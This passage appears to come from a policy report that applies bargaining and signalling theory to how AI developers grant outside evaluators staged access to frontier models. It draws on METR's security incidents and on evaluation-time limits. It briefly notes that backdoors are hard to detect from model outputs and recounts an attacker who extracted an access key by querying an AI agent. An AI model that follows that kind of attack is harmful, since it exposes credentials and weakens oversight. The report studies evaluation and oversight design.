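|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a sure gain of 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Boldness |
| Concession for full access | 0.25 | 0.69 | Caution |
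| Concession for a third of the stake | 0.08 | 0.11 | Caution |

The cautious developer would gain only 0.01 by pretending to be bold in the first negotiation, while the bold one would gain 0.44 by pretending to be cautious in the second. Smaller stages greatly reduce the reward for pretending. With a third of the stake, a bold developer gains only 0.03 by pretending to be cautious, so the evaluator has less reason to doubt what the developer says.

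Pretending to be cautious can also backfire. An evaluator that knows bold developers exaggerate their fear of risk may refuse the larger concession, and a bold developer that holds out for it could lose a worthwhile deal. Cautious developers then suffer too, because they can't easily show that their fear is real. The next section covers menus of offers that separate the bold from the cautious by which offer they choose.

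Caution stops helping a developer bargain if refusing access is just as dangerous as granting it. Suppose a developer that refuses access has a 5% chance of losing 9 because of a flaw that the review would have found. The cautious developer then values refusal at −1.13 and full access at −0.39, so it agrees without any concession. An evaluator can therefore improve its position by showing a developer how much it could lose from an undetected danger, and this works best with the developers that fear large losses most. Emphasising a fear of disaster to get better terms can backfire if the evaluator asks about the disasters that access might prevent.

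To get deeper access or more time, even a risk-tolerant evaluator can also pretend to worry about putting its name to a review that misses a danger. If both sides exaggerate their fears, they may ask for incompatible terms, even though their real attitudes would have allowed a deal.

### What happens in experiments

The main game-theoretic models of bargaining predict that risk aversion is a disadvantage unless the possible agreements are lotteries that can turn out worse than disagreement. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) tested this prediction, including the exception, in three experiments reported in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, and the results supported it.

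The effects were not large, however. Murnighan and colleagues suggest that, for the payoffs they studied, risk aversion may have mattered less than focal points had in earlier experiments. A focal point is an outcome that stands out for reasons unrelated to the parties' preferences, as an equal split often does. In their 1985 working paper on the experiments, they call the confirmation modest and describe focal points as more important than risk aversion at these stakes.

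In an access negotiation, the most obvious focal point may be the last agreement another company signed. An evaluator that already has employee-level access at one developer will naturally ask for the same at the next, whatever either side's attitude to risk. Yet the cautious developer's penalty grows with the amount at stake, so an experiment with small payments could easily understate the penalty for a company negotiating over its most valuable secrets.

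Bargainers also depart from Rubinstein's predictions for reasons unrelated to risk. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, subjects had unequal discount factors, and learning, rationality and fairness all influenced the outcome. Subjects adjusted their opening proposals based on the agreement from the previous period, and the model that fitted the data best included a tendency to refuse unfair offers. An evaluator that used the theory to demand 70% from a nervous developer might get a refusal that the theory doesn't predict.

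Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, studied a situation closer to staged access. Two players negotiated a fixed payment to one of them, and the other received whatever was left of a random amount. The player who carried the risk was not at a disadvantage, contrary to what one would expect. A developer that pays an evaluator a fixed fee and bears the cost of any leak is in much the same position as that player. It can point to a risk that the evaluator doesn't share, whether or not it fears that risk.

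## Can a party show how much risk it will accept?

Developers and evaluators can both gain by exaggerating their fears, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says about them. To be believed, a party has to do something that a party with a different attitude to risk wouldn't find worth copying.

### What makes a signal work

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies this problem in hiring. An employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, one group of workers has a productivity of 1 and another has a productivity of 2, and education changes neither. Getting y units of education costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second group y/2.

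Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get y* of education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer then finds that its beliefs about education were right.

Education works as a signal here only because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. The signal can also be wasteful, because raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the productive workers more and the employer learns nothing new. Spence adds that a signal's cost may be related to one ability and not to another. An expensive signal from an evaluator may therefore be good evidence of its wealth without being any evidence of its honesty.

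A developer that wants to seem bold, perhaps because it is negotiating a fee, can't do so by giving away 0.30, since that costs a bold and a cautious developer the same. Accepting a 5% chance of losing 6 is different. It costs the bold developer of the running example 0.30 and the cautious one 0.55, so if a reputation for boldness is worth something in between, only the bold developer will take the gamble. (The worked figures about access in this section are original calculations.)

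Caution is harder to prove, because a bold developer minds every gamble less than a cautious one does. But a cautious developer can show its caution by paying more for protection than a bold one would. Suppose a security measure would rule out leaks, so that full access brought a sure gain of 1. The bold developer would pay at most 0.50 for the measure, since full access is already worth 0.50 to it without protection. The cautious developer would refuse unprotected access, so if its only other choice is no deal, it would pay up to 1. At a price of 0.70, only the cautious developer would buy. However, a risk-neutral developer that put the chance of a leak at 8% would buy too, so an auditor can't tell from the purchase alone whether a developer dislikes risk or is pessimistic about leaks.

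### Paying now or being bound later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a state's leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their hands with a public commitment that would lose them support at home if they broke it. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

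Tying its hands with a promise of full access can also appeal to a developer. A bold developer loses nothing by making the promise, because it wanted to give full access anyway. A cautious developer that makes the same promise must later either keep it and lose 0.39, or break it and damage its reputation. If the damage would be 0.50, the developer keeps the promise and loses 0.39. If the damage would be only 0.10, it breaks the promise and loses 0.10. The promise therefore proves boldness only if the praise for making it is worth less than the cautious developer's loss from keeping it or from breaking it, whichever is smaller.

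Vague promises are weak evidence of how much risk a party will accept. OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access" left a lot of room to argue over whether the company had kept it, so OpenAI had less to lose by making it.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what the sender does later. Two other combinations are therefore possible. The examples in the table apply Quek's scheme to access agreements.

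| | The sender pays whatever it does later | What the sender pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the time | Sunk cost: building a secure room for evaluators | Reducible cost: a deposit that the developer gets back when it opens the promised stage |
| Paid later | Instalment cost: staff who support the evaluators every month | Tied hands: a public promise that is embarrassing to break |

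Quek also ran experiments on how credible each kind of signal looked. For three of them, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and only a high-cost signal helped. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. A modest deposit might therefore persuade an evaluator where an equally modest gift would not, and it would work even if the public never noticed a broken promise. However, the experiments measured whether a signal was convincing, not whether the sender was honest.

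Real actions often both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that mobilising troops does both, because it costs money and improves the odds of winning a war. In his model, unlike Fearon's, bluffing is possible. Similarly, a developer that gives evaluators desks and company laptops spends money and makes it more conspicuous to throw them out later. Such a step deserves some weight, but Fearon's result that nobody bluffs may not carry over to it.

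In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the same four categories to AI. Public commitments to test models tie a company's hands. Large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems is an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost. In a case study on how companies release language models, they interpret Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until a competitor had released a similar model as a costly signal that the company wanted to avoid a careless race.

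That example also shows how much a signal can leave unclear. Anthropic gave up early revenue, but a company could make the same choice because it disliked risk, because it thought this particular danger was large, or because its product wasn't ready. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warn that signals can be noisy or unintentional, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. They also see a tension between transparency and security. This tension is especially sharp in access negotiations, because a developer that reveals more to show its openness also has more to lose from a leak.

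### Giving up the veto over publication

A developer that gives up its veto over an evaluator's findings, as Anthropic has done for METR, is gambling on what the evaluator will find. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a damaging report, and the developer would lose 3 if it came out. A bold developer counts this gamble as a loss of 0.30, and a cautious one counts it as a loss of 0.40. The gamble therefore meets Spence's condition, though the difference between the two losses is small.

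The developer's attitude to risk matters less than what it expects the evaluator to find. A cautious developer that thinks the chance of a damaging report is only 5% loses 0.20 by giving up the veto, less than the bold developer that puts the chance at 10%. So giving up the veto is better evidence that a developer expects favorable findings than that it is willing to take risks. Wealth matters little, except that a rich company may survive a scandal more easily.

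The concession is also weak evidence of how much risk the developer will accept if the evaluator has too little access to find anything damaging. A developer risks much more by granting the same right to someone who can read its internal messages.

METR's right to object publicly to redactions further constrains Anthropic, because extending a redaction to hide an unwelcome finding could embarrass the company.

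The timing of a concession also matters. By October 2026 evaluators had published their minimum conditions and both leading companies had promised editorial independence, so keeping a veto might have hurt a cautious developer more than giving it up. When outside pressure is strong enough to make both cautious and less cautious developers concede, their concessions no longer distinguish them.

### Spending on security

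In February 2026 METR described how it protects the secrets that developers share with it. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and even among themselves they call it by an invented animal name such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and warns staff that even confirming they *don't* have access to a model can reveal information. It also restricts which devices can log in and monitors its systems for intrusions. These measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers how an organisation's controls are designed on a given date, not how well they work over time.

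An opportunist could do some of this as easily as an honest evaluator. Protection against outside hackers doesn't stop an evaluator from misusing what it has been shown, and an opportunist that planned to sell a secret would also want to keep it from thieves. After its recent fundraising, METR can also afford security staff that an equally honest but smaller evaluator can't, so a developer that judged evaluators by their security budgets would partly be selecting for wealth.

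Controls on the evaluator's own people are better evidence. Letting only the researchers assigned to a model see its outputs is somewhat inconvenient for an honest evaluator, but it denies an opportunist much of what it hoped to take. The controls therefore burden the opportunist more, as Spence's condition requires. They are good evidence only if someone outside the evaluator can check that they exist. An evaluator can use internal logs to catch a dishonest employee, but a dishonest evaluator could ignore them.

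Two incidents soon tested these arrangements. In August, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers, who had no access to sensitive material, had run AI agents on a personal cloud server in March. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and used the key for three weeks on publicly available models. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, which METR cites as one reason nobody noticed. An evaluator that doesn't pay for a loss may be slow to spot it, whatever its attitude to risk.

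In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began to probe METR's public systems. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of evaluation results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly included some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any private data.

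METR then hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and paid for more outside testing. These measures make a future leak less likely, but a developer can infer almost nothing from them about METR's attitude to risk. A cautious evaluator would take them, and so would a risk-neutral one if the incidents had raised its estimate of the chance of a leak or if its clients had insisted.

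The disclosure is better evidence of trustworthiness. If METR's account is true, publishing the details was far less damaging to METR than it would have been to an evaluator that had lost a developer's secrets. The evidence is limited because METR wrote the account and hired the consultants who checked its findings. METR also showed the post to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes after their comments.

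METR's relationships with other developers may be the strongest assurance it can offer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models of four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). If METR misused one company's secrets, it would probably lose the trust of all four. In Hua and Watson's terms, having so much to lose makes METR a good type. Even an honest new evaluator can't offer the same assurance.

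### Letting the other side choose

A party can also offer a menu and see what the other side picks, instead of waiting for a signal. Economists call this screening. In the running example, the evaluator could let the developer choose between full access and a stage with a third of the stake. The bold developer values full access at 0.50 and the small stage at 0.17, so it takes full access. The cautious one values full access at −0.39 and the small stage at 0.10, so it takes the small stage. The evaluator can therefore tell them apart without either having to state its attitude to risk.

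The evaluator can also attach terms to full access, and the bold and cautious developers will still choose differently. It could ask for a concession worth up to 0.33, such as broader publication rights, and the bold developer would still choose full access. Or it could offer a concession worth up to 0.49, and the cautious developer would still turn full access down.

A menu can also lead to agreement where a single tough offer would have failed. Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining example, that full access is worth 1 to the evaluator, a small stage with a third of that access is worth a third, and the evaluator can make one final proposal. It could offer a choice between full access with a concession of 0.43 from the developer and the small stage with a concession of 0.10. Each developer accepts the option meant for it, though only by a narrow margin.

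| What the evaluator proposes | Its gain from a bold developer | Its gain from a cautious developer | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, and the developer concedes 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Full access, and the evaluator concedes 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| A choice of full access or the small stage | 1.43 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The menu is the best of these three proposals when the evaluator puts the chance that the developer is bold between about 18% and 87%. Unlike the tough offer, it also always leads to a deal.

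Insurers face a similar problem when they don't know how much a customer fears a loss. *Monopoly Insurance Under Adverse Selection When Agents Differ in Risk-Aversion* (Landsberger and Meilijson, 1994) considers a single insurer and two types of customer who face the same risk. The insurer does best by selling full cover to the more risk-averse type and partial cover to the other. If nothing limits how much a customer can lose, and the two types feel very differently about heavy losses, the insurer can take almost all the gain from trade by leaving the less risk-averse customer with a tiny chance of a terrible loss. The more risk-averse customer would not accept that risk in exchange for a cheaper policy.

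This trick deters a cautious party from posing as a bold one. An evaluator usually worries instead that a bold developer will pose as cautious to get a better concession. Extra risk can't deter that developer, because it minds risk less, so the evaluator has to make the cautious option smaller or remove its risk. In the menu above, the bold developer keeps a gain of 0.07 because it could have taken the small stage, which it values more than the cautious developer does. If an insurer covered the leak, both types would value the option equally, and the bold one would gain nothing by posing as cautious.

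*Optimal Insurance in a Monopoly* (Ghossoub, Li and Shi, 2025) extends the analysis to a continuous range of attitudes to risk. Using Yaari's dual theory, it finds that a well-designed menu still earns the insurer more than a single policy for everyone. But if each policy has a fixed cost, the insurer stops serving the customers least afraid of risk, who are its least valuable.

Cautious developers are the least valuable counterparts in access negotiations because they open less of their systems. If a developer is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and legal work and preparation cost the evaluator more than about 0.37 per agreement, the evaluator would do better to drop the small stage and deal only with bold developers. Standard contracts would reduce this cost, so they would help cautious developers most.

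So far the menu has worked because the developers differ in only one way. *Competitive Insurance Markets with Two Unobservables* (Smart, 2000) lets customers differ in both their chance of an accident and their aversion to risk, with several insurers competing for them. When differences in risk aversion are large, insurers can no longer use deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) to identify high-risk customers. Customers of different types may end up with the same policy, or insurers may separate them only by charging more than they expect to pay out in claims.

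Choices of cover are hard to interpret because neither type consistently wants more than the other, and the same can happen with access. Suppose a bold developer with poor security has an 8% chance of a leak, while the usual cautious developer has a 5% chance. The cautious developer values the small stage more than the bold one does (0.10 against 0.07), but the bold one values full access more (0.20 against −0.39). A cautious developer with excellent security would also choose full access, so the evaluator would need separate evidence about security to interpret that choice.

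### Why a revealing choice may not last

A menu reveals the most when the developer does not expect to negotiate with the evaluator again. If they will negotiate again, a bold developer has to consider that the evaluator, knowing it will accept more, may ask for wider publication rights or a larger team next time.

Economists call the resulting reluctance the ratchet effect, after planners' practice of raising a factory's target once it had shown what it could produce. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a planner who revises a firm's incentives after seeing its first results. A productive firm may hold back at first so that the planner doesn't ask for more.

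Suppose that revealing its boldness would bring the developer a demand costing x at the next stage. By choosing the small stage now, it gives up 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33 and avoids a cost worth d × x today, where d is its discount factor. It therefore hides when

d × x > 0.33.

With d = 0.9, the developer hides its attitude to risk once x is above 0.37. Much smaller demands are enough in a longer relationship. If the extra demand came at each of the next five stages, the developer would hide its attitude once x was above about 0.09. If the demand came at every stage of a relationship with no end, the threshold would be about 0.04.

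The size of the demand depends on what the evaluator believes. Suppose the first stage offers the free choice described above and the evaluator makes a final proposal in the second. It demands 0.50 from a developer it knows to be bold, which leaves the developer with nothing. If it were sure that only cautious developers choose the small stage, it would offer those developers full access plus a concession of 0.39. A bold developer that had hidden its boldness by choosing the small stage would value this offer at 0.89, so hiding would be well worth it. But if every bold developer hid, choosing the small stage would no longer be evidence of caution. An evaluator that thought the two types equally likely would then offer the menu, which is worth only 0.07 to a bold developer, and hiding would not be worth it.

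In equilibrium, the bold developer hides its type only some of the time, about 22% if the two types are equally common at the start. An evaluator that sees a developer choose the small stage therefore still thinks there is an 18% chance that the developer is bold. This makes the evaluator indifferent between the generous offer and the menu, and it chooses the generous offer just often enough to keep the bold developer indifferent between hiding and revealing its type. The developer's first choice is still informative, but less so than in a single round.

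The evaluator could try to pay the bold developer to reveal itself. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a regulator and a firm with hidden costs, and found that if the first payment is large enough to make an efficient firm reveal itself, an inefficient one may also take the payment and then leave. In the running example, a payment above 0.49 would tempt the cautious developer to accept full access once and withdraw before the heavier demands began. With d = 0.9, the evaluator can therefore use a payment to get an honest choice only if the later demand costs the bold developer less than about 0.91.

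Laffont and Tirole also showed that if a firm's costs can lie anywhere in a continuous range, no first-period contract makes every type of firm reveal its costs. A firm that pretends to be very slightly less efficient than it is loses almost nothing now, because the best choice for the type it imitates is nearly the same as its own, and it gets noticeably better terms later. Real attitudes to risk probably form a range too, so a repeated menu may sort developers into rough groups without revealing each one's exact attitude.

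Evaluators can also be held to their past concessions. If an evaluator produces a useful report after six days on site, the next developer may offer only six days. If it accepts a narrow scope to gain access, it may have trouble arguing later that it can't work with one. An evaluator willing to sign a partial review therefore has some reason to appear more demanding than it is.

### A promise not to reopen the terms

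If the evaluator could commit to offering the same menu at every stage, the extra demand x would be zero. The bold developer would then lose 0.33 at every stage by hiding, so it would go back to choosing full access. With one later stage and d = 0.9, a promise to keep the extra demand below 0.37 would also be enough.

The evaluator may want to break this promise and ask for more once a developer has shown that it is bold. An evaluator concerned about public safety could feel that it ought to ask. A contract can prevent this if it fixes the terms of later stages in advance.

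A contract helps less when both sides want to change it. Suppose a developer has chosen the small stage and so seems cautious. The evaluator gains 0.43, but it would gain 0.61 from full access with a concession of 0.39, and a slightly larger concession would make the developer better off too. Neither side would go to court to stop such a change. Yet if bold developers expect it, they will also choose the small stage and wait for the better offer. To keep the menu informative, the evaluator has to refuse a deal that appears to benefit both sides.

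A later model may be far more dangerous than the one the parties had in mind when they agreed on terms, and the old terms shouldn't prevent a proper examination of it. But a developer can't easily tell whether an evaluator is asking for more access because the model has changed or because the evaluator has learned that the developer will agree. The developer could tell more easily if the terms depended on the model's measured capabilities rather than on what the developer accepted last time.

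Competition between evaluators could partly replace a promise not to exploit what they learn about a developer's attitude to risk. Ghossoub and colleagues recall Stiglitz's 1977 finding that a customer's attitude to risk is valuable information for a monopoly insurer, while competing insurers that know the risk offer everyone full cover at cost. Similarly, an evaluator can't exploit a developer's known boldness if the developer can hire an equally good evaluator on ordinary terms. Few organisations can do this work today, so an evaluator with rare skills has more power to exploit what it learns, and its promise not to do so matters more.

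Even if an evaluator keeps its promise, the promise limits only that evaluator's demands. Other evaluators can see the published terms and demand the same, and a legislature can make them compulsory. A bold developer that expects this has a reason to hide its attitude to risk from the public as well as from the evaluator.

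## How deep should a stage go, and how long should it last?

A menu of stages is useful only if it includes a stage both sides can accept. The evaluator has to see enough to trust its conclusion, and the developer won't show so much that the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit. Many depths of access may meet both conditions, or none may.

### Enough to reassure, not enough to expose

Countries face the same difficulty when they try to limit weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals rarely agree to the balance of power that an arms race would produce, when doing so would save the cost of the race. They argue that the difficulty lies in inspections, which can show that a country isn't cheating but also reveal things that would help an enemy.

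In their model, one country can arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitoring country can attack or build up its own forces, or it can offer a settlement. The other country decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in new weapons. Let k be the cost of a secret attempt to arm, λ the chance that it succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitoring country detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Under a deal, the monitoring country rewards restraint with better terms and withdraws them if it catches the other arming. The country that could arm keeps to the deal if

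d × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k.

Here d is the discount factor. S is everything the two countries save by having a deal, so it is the largest reward on offer. G is the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught and punished. The left side is the country's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Solving for τ gives the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The requirement is stricter when a country could arm quickly or the weapons would greatly change the balance of power.

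The security requirement limits openness to the highest level at which the monitoring country would still prefer to keep the deal. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, or notice that the army is weaker than claimed. If the monitoring country learns enough, it does better by breaking the deal and using what it knows. When the security limit is below the minimum openness set by the transparency requirement, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

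Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitoring country would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so neither side would lose anything militarily by signing. The obstacle to agreement is therefore the other information that inspectors pick up.

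The main example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission.

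Coe and Vaynman study cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They chose the cases for variety, so their evidence can show that the trade-off occurs in very different settings, but not how often it determines the outcome.

The trade-off is worst when a banned activity is easy to hide and takes place near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants, but a country could build the weapons at many military bases, so inspectors would need to see much more to be equally sure. A similar difference exists inside an AI company. An evaluator can read dated records to check whether the company tested a model before release. To check whether the training data contained dangerous biology, the evaluator may have to open datasets that a competitor would want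 to see.

The comparison with arms control overstates one difficulty of access, because in the model the country that inspects is also the one that would exploit what it learns. An evaluator usually doesn't compete with the developer and can sign a contract that a court will enforce, whereas no court can stop a country from bombing a base it has inspected. A developer should therefore be able to tolerate more openness than a government can, but contracts don't reduce how much the evaluator needs to see.

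### When do the two ranges overlap?

Let z be the depth of access, from 0 for no access to 1 for full access. Suppose an evaluator with access z detects a danger, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−3z), and the chance of a leak is 0.1z². As z increases, detection improves quickly at first and then levels off, while the chance of a leak grows slowly at first and then faster. These functions are illustrative. The results derived from them are original calculations, as are the other worked figures in this section that have no cited source.

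Only the chance of a leak changes with depth here. The developer's gain stays at 1 and its possible loss stays at 9. The 5% chance in the running example corresponds to a depth of about 0.71.

| Depth of access | Chance of detecting a danger | Chance of a leak | Value to the bold developer | Value to the cautious developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 63% | 1.1% | +0.89 | +0.66 |
| 0.54 | 80% | 2.9% | +0.71 | +0.16 |
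| 0.77 | 90% | 5.9% | +0.41 | −0.60 |
| 1.00 | 95% | 10% | 0 | −1.47 |

An evaluator that needs 80% detection requires a depth of at least 0.54. The cautious developer accepts a leak chance of up to about 3.5%, which it reaches at a depth of 0.59. Any depth between 0.54 and 0.59 therefore suits both. If the evaluator needs 90% detection, it requires a depth of 0.77, and only the bold developer can agree.

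The detection rate an evaluator requires depends on how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false alarm. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. If a test that detects 80% of dangerous models finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. With 90% detection, it falls to about 1.1%. By the alarm rule from the start of this report, an evaluator that considers a missed danger 45 times as bad as a false alarm is just willing to sign after a clean test with 80% detection. One that considers it 90 times as bad needs 90% detection.

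The required depth also rises with the initial chance that the model is dangerous. If that chance is 20% instead of 10%, the less demanding evaluator needs 91% detection and a depth of 0.81, which is more than the cautious developer will accept. Agreement is therefore hardest to reach for the models that most need a review. Charnock and colleagues also match depth to danger. They suggest that AL1, the shallowest of their three access levels, may be enough for a minor update, while AL3, the deepest, may suit a model whose capabilities have jumped suddenly.

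Each side knows only its own attitude to risk, so neither can tell whether the ranges of depth they would accept overlap. Two kinds of evaluator and two kinds of developer make four possible pairings, and only the demanding evaluator and the cautious developer have no acceptable depth in common. But a bold developer that claims it can't go beyond 0.59, hoping for a concession, will lose a demanding evaluator it could have agreed with. An evaluator that needs only 0.54 but asks for 0.77 will lose a cautious developer. After talks fail, neither side can be sure whether a deal was impossible or someone exaggerated.

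When the ranges really don't overlap, the parties can try to change them. A concession worth 0.60 would make the cautious developer willing to go to a depth of 0.77. Security improvements that cut the chance of a leak at every depth by about 41% would also work. Shrinking the stakes so that the developer's gain and loss both grew in proportion to depth would help less, raising its limit from 0.59 to 0.70, which is still short of what a demanding evaluator needs.

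Compromise may be harder than the smooth curves suggest. A backdoor is hard to find from outputs alone, so the chance of detecting one may stay near zero until the evaluator can examine the model's internals. In that case, a moderate depth would add risk and hardly any assurance. The chance of a leak can also jump, for example when the evaluator receives a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. With jumps like these, the parties would need to ask which items of access the evaluator's conclusion depends on, because they would learn very little from an average depth.

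### What the developer has shown it can't take back

A country can expel inspectors, and a developer can close an evaluator's account, but the inspectors and evaluators will remember what they saw. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, raised the problem this creates for anyone who sells information. As Anton and Yao (2002) summarise it in *The Sale of Ideas*, a buyer can't judge an idea before seeing it and may have little reason to pay for it afterwards.

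A developer that wants credit for its safety evidence is in a similar position. The evaluator can't judge the evidence's value without studying it, and after that the developer can't withdraw the evidence if it dislikes the verdict or the terms. The evaluator has the same problem with its private tests, which a developer can't judge until it has seen them.

Anton and Yao study how a seller can disclose part of an idea to prove the value of the rest. Two rival firms are trying to develop the same product, and each would succeed with probability α on its own. The seller's idea would raise this probability to θ, which only the seller knows. A firm makes a profit, P, only if it succeeds and its rival fails.

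The seller first shows both firms part of the idea, enough to raise their chance of success to r, and they can use that part for free. The firms then bid for the rest by offering contracts that pay the seller one amount if the buyer makes the profit and another if it doesn't. The second amount can be negative, which means the seller pays the buyer, but that payment can't exceed the seller's wealth, L, which works as a bond.

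In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, it discloses

r = L/P + (1 − L/(αP)) × θ.

A seller with a better idea discloses more, so the firms can work out the value of the whole idea from the part they have seen. A seller with a weaker idea may know enough to make the same disclosure, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because the buyer would be less likely to succeed and the seller would be more likely to forfeit its bond.

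Suppose the profit is 100, each firm has a 40% chance of success on its own, and the full idea would raise that chance to 80%. A seller with a bond of 10 has to give away enough of the idea to raise both firms' chances to 70%, and expects to earn 10 from the rest. With a bond of 30, the seller gives away only enough to raise them to 50% and expects to earn 30, out of a possible 40. The earnings equal the bond only because of the numbers chosen. The seller's earnings shrink towards zero as the bond does.

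Anton and Yao's model suggests that a developer can make its claims more credible by showing something valuable, such as a sample of its incident records, before the terms are settled. It also suggests that the developer needs to show less in advance if it will lose something, such as a deposit, when the rest turns out badly. The comparison has limits, because an evaluator doesn't bid for secrets and the developer hopes the evaluator will never use them. In the model, the signal is credible because the seller gives away a part of the idea that is valuable to the buyers. A developer that showed an evaluator only harmless material would give up nothing and so prove very little.

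Sellers of ideas often waive confidentiality agreements, even though these would protect them. *Attracting skeptical buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) explains that a seller may give up the right to sue because a sceptical buyer won't take part otherwise. An evaluator that works with several developers has a comparable reason to be wary of a broad agreement, since one developer could later accuse it of passing on something it had learned from another.

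Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, consider an agent who can prove her competence to a firm that may hire her. Once she has proved it, the firm has what it wanted to know and may refuse to pay, which is a hold-up problem. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that gradual disclosure helps, and that it can be best for the agent to give away some of the information at the start and sell the rest a little at a time, although she still gets only part of the information's value.

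Sharing information in small pieces limits how much one side loses if the other breaks a promise. If a seller hands over information worth 1 in ten equal pieces, with a payment due after each, a buyer who stops paying gets only 0.1 for free. A developer could similarly show one set of documents, wait for the evaluator's preliminary assessment, and then show the next. This requires pieces that are worth little without the others. An engineer who has seen nine tenths of a design may be able to guess the rest, and the developer will then have given away the last piece without meaning to.

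Hörner and Skrzypacz show that the agent does better with a third party, who allows her to extract the maximum surplus. An earlier version of the paper describes this third party as a mediator. An auditor that studies private evidence and publishes only a conclusion has a similar role between a developer and the public. Arrow's problem remains, though, because the developer still has to show the evidence to the auditor.

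Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation revealed no methods or data, but METR could rely on it only as far as it trusted OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues expect the amount of detail a company shares about its internal tests to depend on its priorities. A company that puts security first may offer only yes-or-no attestations, one that gives security and accuracy similar weight may describe its methods, and one that puts accuracy first may hand over full transcripts. The company's choice is therefore some evidence of its attitude to risk, though it also reflects how well the company can protect what it shares.

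### How many days are enough?

The length of a stage raises a similar conflict. The evaluator wants time to search, but each day may burden the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They rely on existing tools and public tests, and usually have no time to design new methods, build the software that lets a model carry out long tasks, or repeat a test that failed. More time makes them more likely to find hidden capabilities. It can also make them less likely to overstate a danger, because they can repeat their tests. But a longer window requires more supervision by the developer's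 staff and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model so much in 20 business days that the evaluators' results no longer describe the version it releases.

A longer stage can make an evaluator much more likely to find a danger. An evaluator with a 10% chance of finding a danger on each day of testing has a 41% chance of finding it within five days and an 88% chance within twenty. If the evaluator has to spend the first five days setting up its tools, those chances fall to zero and 79%.

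Each clean day also makes the next day less valuable, because the evaluator becomes more confident that there is nothing to find. Let q be the initial chance that the model is dangerous. After n days without a finding, Bayes' rule puts the remaining chance at

qₙ = q × 0.9ⁿ/(1 − q + q × 0.9ⁿ).

One more day of testing finds a danger with probability 0.1 × qₙ. If releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of H, and the developer can fix any danger it learns about, the day is worth 0.1 × qₙ × H on average. If a day's delay costs c, testing should continue as long as

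0.1 × qₙ × H > c.

qₙ only falls as clean days accumulate, so if one day isn't worthwhile, no later day will be. Checking whether each day is worthwhile in turn is therefore enough to find the best time to stop.

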